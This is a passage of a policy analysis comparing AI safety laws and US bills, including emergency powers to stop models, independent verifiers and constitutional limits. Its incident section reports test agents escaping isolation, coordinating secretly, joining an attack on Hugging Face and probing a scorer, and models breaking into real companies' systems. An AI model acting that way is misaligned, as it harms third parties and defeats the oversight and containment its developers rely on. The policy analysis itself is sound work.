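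| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Registration, safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports | None for officials | Developer tests its own models | Fines only |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Similar disclosures, plus audit summaries | Developer's auditor checks compliance | Developer tests its own models | No power to stop a release |
| China's generative AI rules | Security assessment and filing | Accounts for questioning the model | Company first, then officials | No public service until the regulator accepts the filing |

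### The gap around internal use

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with models that companies use only internally. A regulator may need to know how a company uses a model to establish that the law covers the model, but may need the law's authority to get that information.

Suppose a developer's office in Dublin has an unreleased model that may be writing code for the company's products. The AI Act probably covers the model if it is, but probably doesn't if staff are only experimenting with it. The company's usage records would show which is true, but the company can refuse to hand them over by arguing that it is only experimenting. The Commission could insist and threaten a fine, and the company could take the dispute to court while its staff kept using the model. The Commission might not get that far, because it might never learn that the model is being used.

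The duty to notify the Commission about large training runs partly avoids this circularity because it depends on computing power instead of use. The Commission learns which company to ask, but not whether the model is allowed to change code, start training runs or give instructions to other AI systems. Those permissions can also change from week to week. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act is designed for systems with clear boundaries when their developers deploy them and fairly stable risks afterwards. An agent used inside a company may not have clear boundaries or stable risks.

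In 2026, AI models caused harm outside the companies developing them while still being tested or restricted to internal use. In July, OpenAI internally tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and set up their own message board. They escaped onto the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

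Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. A law that applied only to released models would not have covered that model.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a Google cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise. Google disclosed the break-ins in September, after Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models.

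These cases don't fit neatly into the laws in force. Some lawyers told reporters that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test falls into that category once the model reaches the internet. But the Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in doesn't fit that definition well. The Commission would have a stronger case against any model that was already on the market when it took part. It could also invoke its view of the lifecycle against Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an early version of which broke into an organisation in January, before the model went on sale in February.

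OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. California's narrower law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. That might apply to agents that evaded a scorer, but only if their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules that found no duty to report near misses, which are often the best warning of a later disaster.

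A power to stop releases wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. An order to stop the test would have come too late, since OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. Perez's study of about 1,200 incidents in which AI caused harm found a similar problem, with nobody stopping the system in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, people usually lacked the legal authority in cases of economic or informational harm, but more often lacked the technical means in cases involving AI agents. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is plausible. It suggests that an agency would need to check a developer's containment and monitoring before a dangerous test began.

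## Bills that would let the US government test or stop a model

Several members of Congress have proposed letting the government examine or stop a dangerous model before it causes harm. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would make private verification compulsory and let the government suspend a model, including one that its developer uses only internally.

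LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

The FRONTIER Act would require any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new model by its release date and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the count includes operations used for later substantial modifications, so heavy post-training could push a model over the threshold.

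A "large" developer also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. It would have to register, publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an annual auditor, and send officials regular summaries of the risks from its internal use. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape".

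The revenue thresholds leave a serious gap. Suppose a company raises $20 billion from investors, trains the most capable model in the world and uses it only for its own research, selling nothing. Unless the company belongs to a group with enough revenue, it would count as neither large nor very large. It would have no IVO or safety framework, and officials wouldn't get summaries of its internal use. They could still issue an emergency order against it, but they would have little chance of knowing when to. Leicht worried about this kind of company, one that expects its model to matter more than its sales. Dropping the revenue thresholds and keeping the spending ones would close the gap.

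The Commerce Department could raise all these thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let a developer build a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### What the private verifiers could do

A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted documents, records, staff and systems, and any other information the IVO reasonably needs. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the findings first, whereas Anthropic could when METR assessed Mythos 5.1. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

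No American law in force gives outsiders this much access. But a developer and the IVO could disagree about what "systems" covers. The developer might offer only a chat interface when the IVO wanted to fine-tune the model or read its internal activity. The European regulation avoids much of this ambiguity by listing the weights and every level of access that employees have. The American bill would require the IVO to describe any important limit on its access in its report, and a developer that refused access could owe up to $1 million a day.

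The standard developers have to meet is weaker. Their safeguards must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of each. The model in the earlier example, with an expected harm of $10 billion, would pass if its developer could show $15 billion in expected benefits, even if the developer had skipped a $100 million safeguard that would halve the risk. A court applying negligence law would consider whether the developer had skipped a cheap precaution, but that isn't part of the test under this standard.

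A developer could also resist its IVO's advice. It would have 14 days to submit a plan for responding to a report, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The bill fines a developer for not responding but sets no fine for an inadequate plan. The Under Secretary could write stricter minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but making rules takes months. Officials who received a report that a company's safeguards were inadequate might therefore have no quick way to act on it unless the risk was "imminent".

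The developer would choose and pay its IVO, subject to conflict-of-interest rules. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, but it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. It would have much less to lose than the insurers that Weil prefers. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, which could help to keep the IVO honest. The wording seems to allow a different IVO to do this, which would work like the repeat readings in Gujarat.

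### Whether officials could run the model

The July text does not give officials the right to run a model themselves. Its access clauses cover only the annual auditor and the IVO. Officials could read the IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials and order another assessment, but private testers would do the testing. CAISI could test a model only if the developer agreed, as is the case now.

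This creates a problem for emergency orders. If the secretary has published methods for judging the risk in question, the department has to apply them before the secretary can make a final finding. But the bill doesn't require the developer to provide the model for this purpose. Officials might know exactly what to look for, but they would have no right to test the model and would depend on the developer's goodwill or the IVO's results. The FAA did have the right to test MCAS, though it didn't know what to look for. Congress could fix this easily by giving the Under Secretary the same access as an IVO.

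### How an emergency order would work

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached". The stick is the secretary's power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. This power applies to any company that has trained or started to train such a model, whatever its revenue.

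An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or channels, and it could apply only while specified safeguards are missing. Officials could therefore have required just the narrow repair that ended the dispute over Fable. By default, an order would also cover fine-tuned copies and later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by renaming a copy.

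The process would start with a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Before issuing it, the secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. If both sides used all the time available, the process would run as follows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect |
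| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary to hold the hearing and rule |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it for up to another 90 days |

A provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the secretary's ruling, whichever is earlier, so a developer could shorten the order by asking for a hearing early. If the developer asked on day 1, the secretary would have to rule by day 31, and the order would lapse by day 38 at the latest.

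At the hearing, the secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. That is much better than the verbal evidence Anthropic got in June. But the secretary who issued the order would also rule on the company's challenge to it.

A court could review the evidence only after a final order. The federal district court in Washington could then overturn the order if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or unlawful. It would have to set a timetable within ten days of the lawsuit, and the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no judge would examine the evidence for it. The only exception would be for claims that the emergency power itself, or the secretary's position under the bill, is unconstitutional.

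A company that broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day. Fines alone might not deter the company in the earlier example, which would lose $3 billion by delaying its release, because they would take at least 300 days to reach that amount. But anyone who deliberately broke an order, or told others to, could also go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably worry an executive more. The attorney general could also get an injunction without proving that the violation would cause irreparable harm.

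### Whether an "imminent" test comes too late

The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent" broadly enough that officials would not have to wait until a disaster was hours away to use its emergency power. The definition covers "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

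The bill's wording, read literally, requires the risk to be present or close, but the harm could be years away. If a model would let a competent biology student make a dangerous virus, the risk would begin on the day of its release, even if an attack came three years later. The secretary could therefore act before the release. A developer's lawyers would argue that "imminent" must mean something stricter, and a judge might agree. Congress could avoid that dispute by removing the word or by stating that the harm itself needn't be near.

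Even with a broad definition, the secretary would have to learn about the danger in time. Jim Germer argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026) that oversight under the bill would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. He has a point about records. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep their assessment reports for five years, but it doesn't require developers to keep logs of what their models did. Anthropic was able to discover its January break-in months later because it still had the transcripts.

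The bill is stronger on incident reporting. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, so the duty is wider than California's. This duty would have covered the attack on Hugging Face once OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

Verification would also start slowly. The department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the largest developers wouldn't need an IVO until a year after the department licensed the first IVO able to take on the work. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the department used all 180 days, the duty to hire an IVO would begin around July 2028. The emergency power has no such delay, so for about 18 months the secretary could stop a model but would have no IVO reports to inform that decision.

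### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

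The thresholds for blocking a model are the same as in the FRONTIER Act (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), but the list of dangers is shorter. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control, and leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to block a model to a federal judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary acts first and a judge reviews the order later. Requiring a judge's agreement first would protect companies from a careless or vindictive official, and federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when the facts are clear. But if METR's reviewers couldn't confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models, a judge would often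 struggle to decide that a risk was imminent, and the model would stay on sale in the meantime.

Shakeel Hashim, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. He would be right if the new test replaced existing powers, such as the export law the government used in June. Narrower powers might be an improvement in some respects, given how badly that episode went, but they would also protect the company that wrote the draft. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes the company calling its proposals "sensible policies".

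Senators from both parties worked on a different approach in September. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce a bill within a week. It would have put a "duty of care" on developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a role for the federal courts. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the proposal would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

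A power to demand proof would be useful before a release because officials wouldn't have to find the fault themselves. For example, a company that hadn't tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would have nothing to show them. Under a duty of care, however, nobody would know what counted as reasonable until officials or courts had decided some cases.

The day after that first report, senators already disagreed about how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

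### Proposals since the election

On 19 November three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announces compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties, along with an emergency power to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". That phrase seems stricter than the FRONTIER Act's definition because it emphasizes immediate danger. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the bill's text, so they could still define it more broadly.

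The SAFE AI Act would set minimum requirements that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. It would largely replace the California, New York and Illinois laws. A single national standard is easier for companies to follow, but states couldn't fill the gap if the federal department enforced it badly.

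Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, he promises oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". He would require approval before a model is released, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a developer publish its report and launch the model on the same day unless the secretary intervenes.

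Schiff had earlier written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that "truly independent monitors" within AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions, and he wanted a law to require them everywhere. Dario Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly proposed requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each frontier developer. It would also let the government block risky training, and it suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

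Amodei's plan goes further than the draft his company circulated in October, which would let the government block only a model's release or use. If the main danger is that AI speeds up AI research, a wait before internal deployment would also address it better than a wait before release. But it would be a heavy burden on developers. If a developer produced a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would prevent it from using each model in its research for about half the time before the next one arrived.

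Another bill, which opponents blocked, would have given the government 45 days of access to new models, about three times as long as METR had for Mythos 5.1. It would also have given the government the right to test, which the FRONTIER Act lacks, but access alone wouldn't let officials act on what they found.

Two other House bills are narrower. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* adds that the Homeland Security secretary would have a leading role. The shutdown requirement addresses the weakness Perez found in incidents involving AI agents, where people often had no technical means of stopping the system. The second bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track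 how well AI systems can develop new models on their own, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides.

| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Who checks | Who decides | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Licensed IVOs | Commerce secretary, then a court | Overrides state rules in three areas |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk from three listed dangers | Registered evaluators | Federal judge | Overrides some |
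| Senate talks | Unsafe model | Company proves its reasonable steps | Government, with a role for courts | Overrides them |
| SAFE AI outline | Serious and immediate danger | Outside checkers | Federal government | Leaves states free to go further |

### Capture and delay

David Sacks has called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, and he can point out that large developers are helping to design their own supervision. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and Anthropic has its own draft.

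The worry about capture is reasonable, but it applies more to some clauses than others. The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, so they would do little to protect those companies from start-ups. A deep audit costing a few million dollars would add little to the cost of competing at that level. Capture is more likely in the choice of test and of who judges. Anthropic's draft has a shorter list of dangers than the FRONTIER Act and puts a court between officials and a stop order, as one would expect from a company that feared being stopped. Large developers could also influence the licensing rules for IVOs, because they know more about the technology than the officials who write the rules.

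Delay is a stronger argument against requiring approval before release than against the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't make developers wait by default. Congress could require approval only for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, but developers would then have a strong reason to describe their new models as small improvements.

### Political misuse

The president can fire a commerce secretary at any time, and the June order showed the risk of letting such an official act without a set procedure. The FRONTIER Act would provide much of what that order lacked. The secretary would have to describe the danger in writing, state the conditions for ending the order, describe any fix that would solve the problem, and notify Congress within three days. If the company asked for an order to end, the secretary would have 14 days to answer.

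The bill is also meant to prevent officials from using other laws instead. Its emergency section would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick gave a different reason in his June letter, the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. An official who wanted to avoid the new procedure could give that reason again. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the official's motive, which is difficult to prove when officials don't publish their evidence.

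Provisional orders could also be abused. A secretary who wanted to hurt a company could suspend its new model a day before launch, hold the hearing as late as possible, and let the order lapse on day 45. By then a competitor might have launched, and no court would have looked at the evidence. The secretary couldn't issue another order on the same facts, but one delay might be enough to hurt the company. The department would at least have to explain its actions to Congress.

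### Too few experts

All the bills depend on officials who understand the tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would license IVOs, judge their methods, read their reports and advise on emergency orders. But the only fees in the bill would pay for the register of developers. Without separate funding, the new office would have the same problem as CAISI and more duties to carry out.

Relying on IVOs wouldn't solve the shortage, because the same few people are qualified for both jobs. IVOs also have to be independent of the AI industry, which could exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. The time limit for hiring an IVO starts running once a single IVO has capacity for a new client. In the worst case, all the largest developers would have to use the same overworked IVO, which would make it hard for the department to revoke that IVO's licence.

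A general levy on large developers could pay for more public experts. Even $20 million a year from each of five companies would give an agency ten times CAISI's current budget.

### Constitutional limits

The US Constitution restricts each of these powers differently. The First Amendment limits the government's ability to make companies speak as well as its ability to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, as long as the requirement was reasonable. Courts would probably uphold a requirement to publish test scores or incident dates on similar reasoning.

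A requirement that developers publish opinions about risk is more open to legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably forced the companies to express views on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that the chance of its model escaping control is just as controversial. A requirement to report confidentially to a regulator is easier to defend, because the government has long required companies to file information it needs to enforce the law.

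The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets, in that case a company's pesticide data, could count as property. If officials had promised to keep the data secret and then disclosed it, the government might owe compensation. But a company that submitted data knowing that the law allowed disclosure couldn't claim compensation later. An AI law should therefore state from the start what officials may publish.

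The Fourth Amendment is the main obstacle to inspections. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) requires a workplace-safety inspector to get a warrant if the owner refuses entry. The inspector can get one by showing that the business was chosen under a neutral plan. Courts make exceptions for closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four, including mining and gun sales. The Court also held that a hotel must have a chance to challenge a demand for its guest records before it is punished for refusing.

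AI development isn't on that list, so an agency should expect to need a warrant or a demand that the company can contest before complying. This would rarely be a serious problem if the law also required the company to preserve its logs in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines could be a problem, because they might build up while a developer challenged an IVO's demand in court. Using a private inspector wouldn't necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment either. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways ran under federal rules.

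The hardest question about licensing is whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In 1999, another appeals court struck down licensing rules for exporting encryption code, but it withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. The case for protecting model weights is weaker, because nobody can read an idea from billions of numbers. A chatbot's answers look like speech to the person reading them, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, early in a lawsuit, to treat them as protected speech.

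A rule about what a model can do, such as break into computers, is much more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a rule about the opinions it expresses. China's test for "core socialist values" would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States. A developer that publishes its weights could compare itself to a scientist publishing code, but a developer that trains a model for internal use would find it harder to claim that it was speaking to anyone.

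If courts treated a release as speech, an approval requirement would have to meet strict conditions. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, requires the censor to carry the burden of proof, decide quickly and go to court promptly. A rule that kept a model off the market whenever an agency missed its deadline would probably be struck down. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order would also be vulnerable, because it could last 45 days before any judge examined the evidence, and the developer would have to sue.

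Courts give the government more room to act in emergencies when the First Amendment isn't involved. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city officials seize and destroy spoiled poultry before giving the owner a hearing. A dangerous model could justify acting as quickly. Congress could keep that speed and reduce the legal risk by making the secretary ask the Washington court to confirm each provisional order within a week. That would also make it much harder to hold back a company's launch for political reasons.
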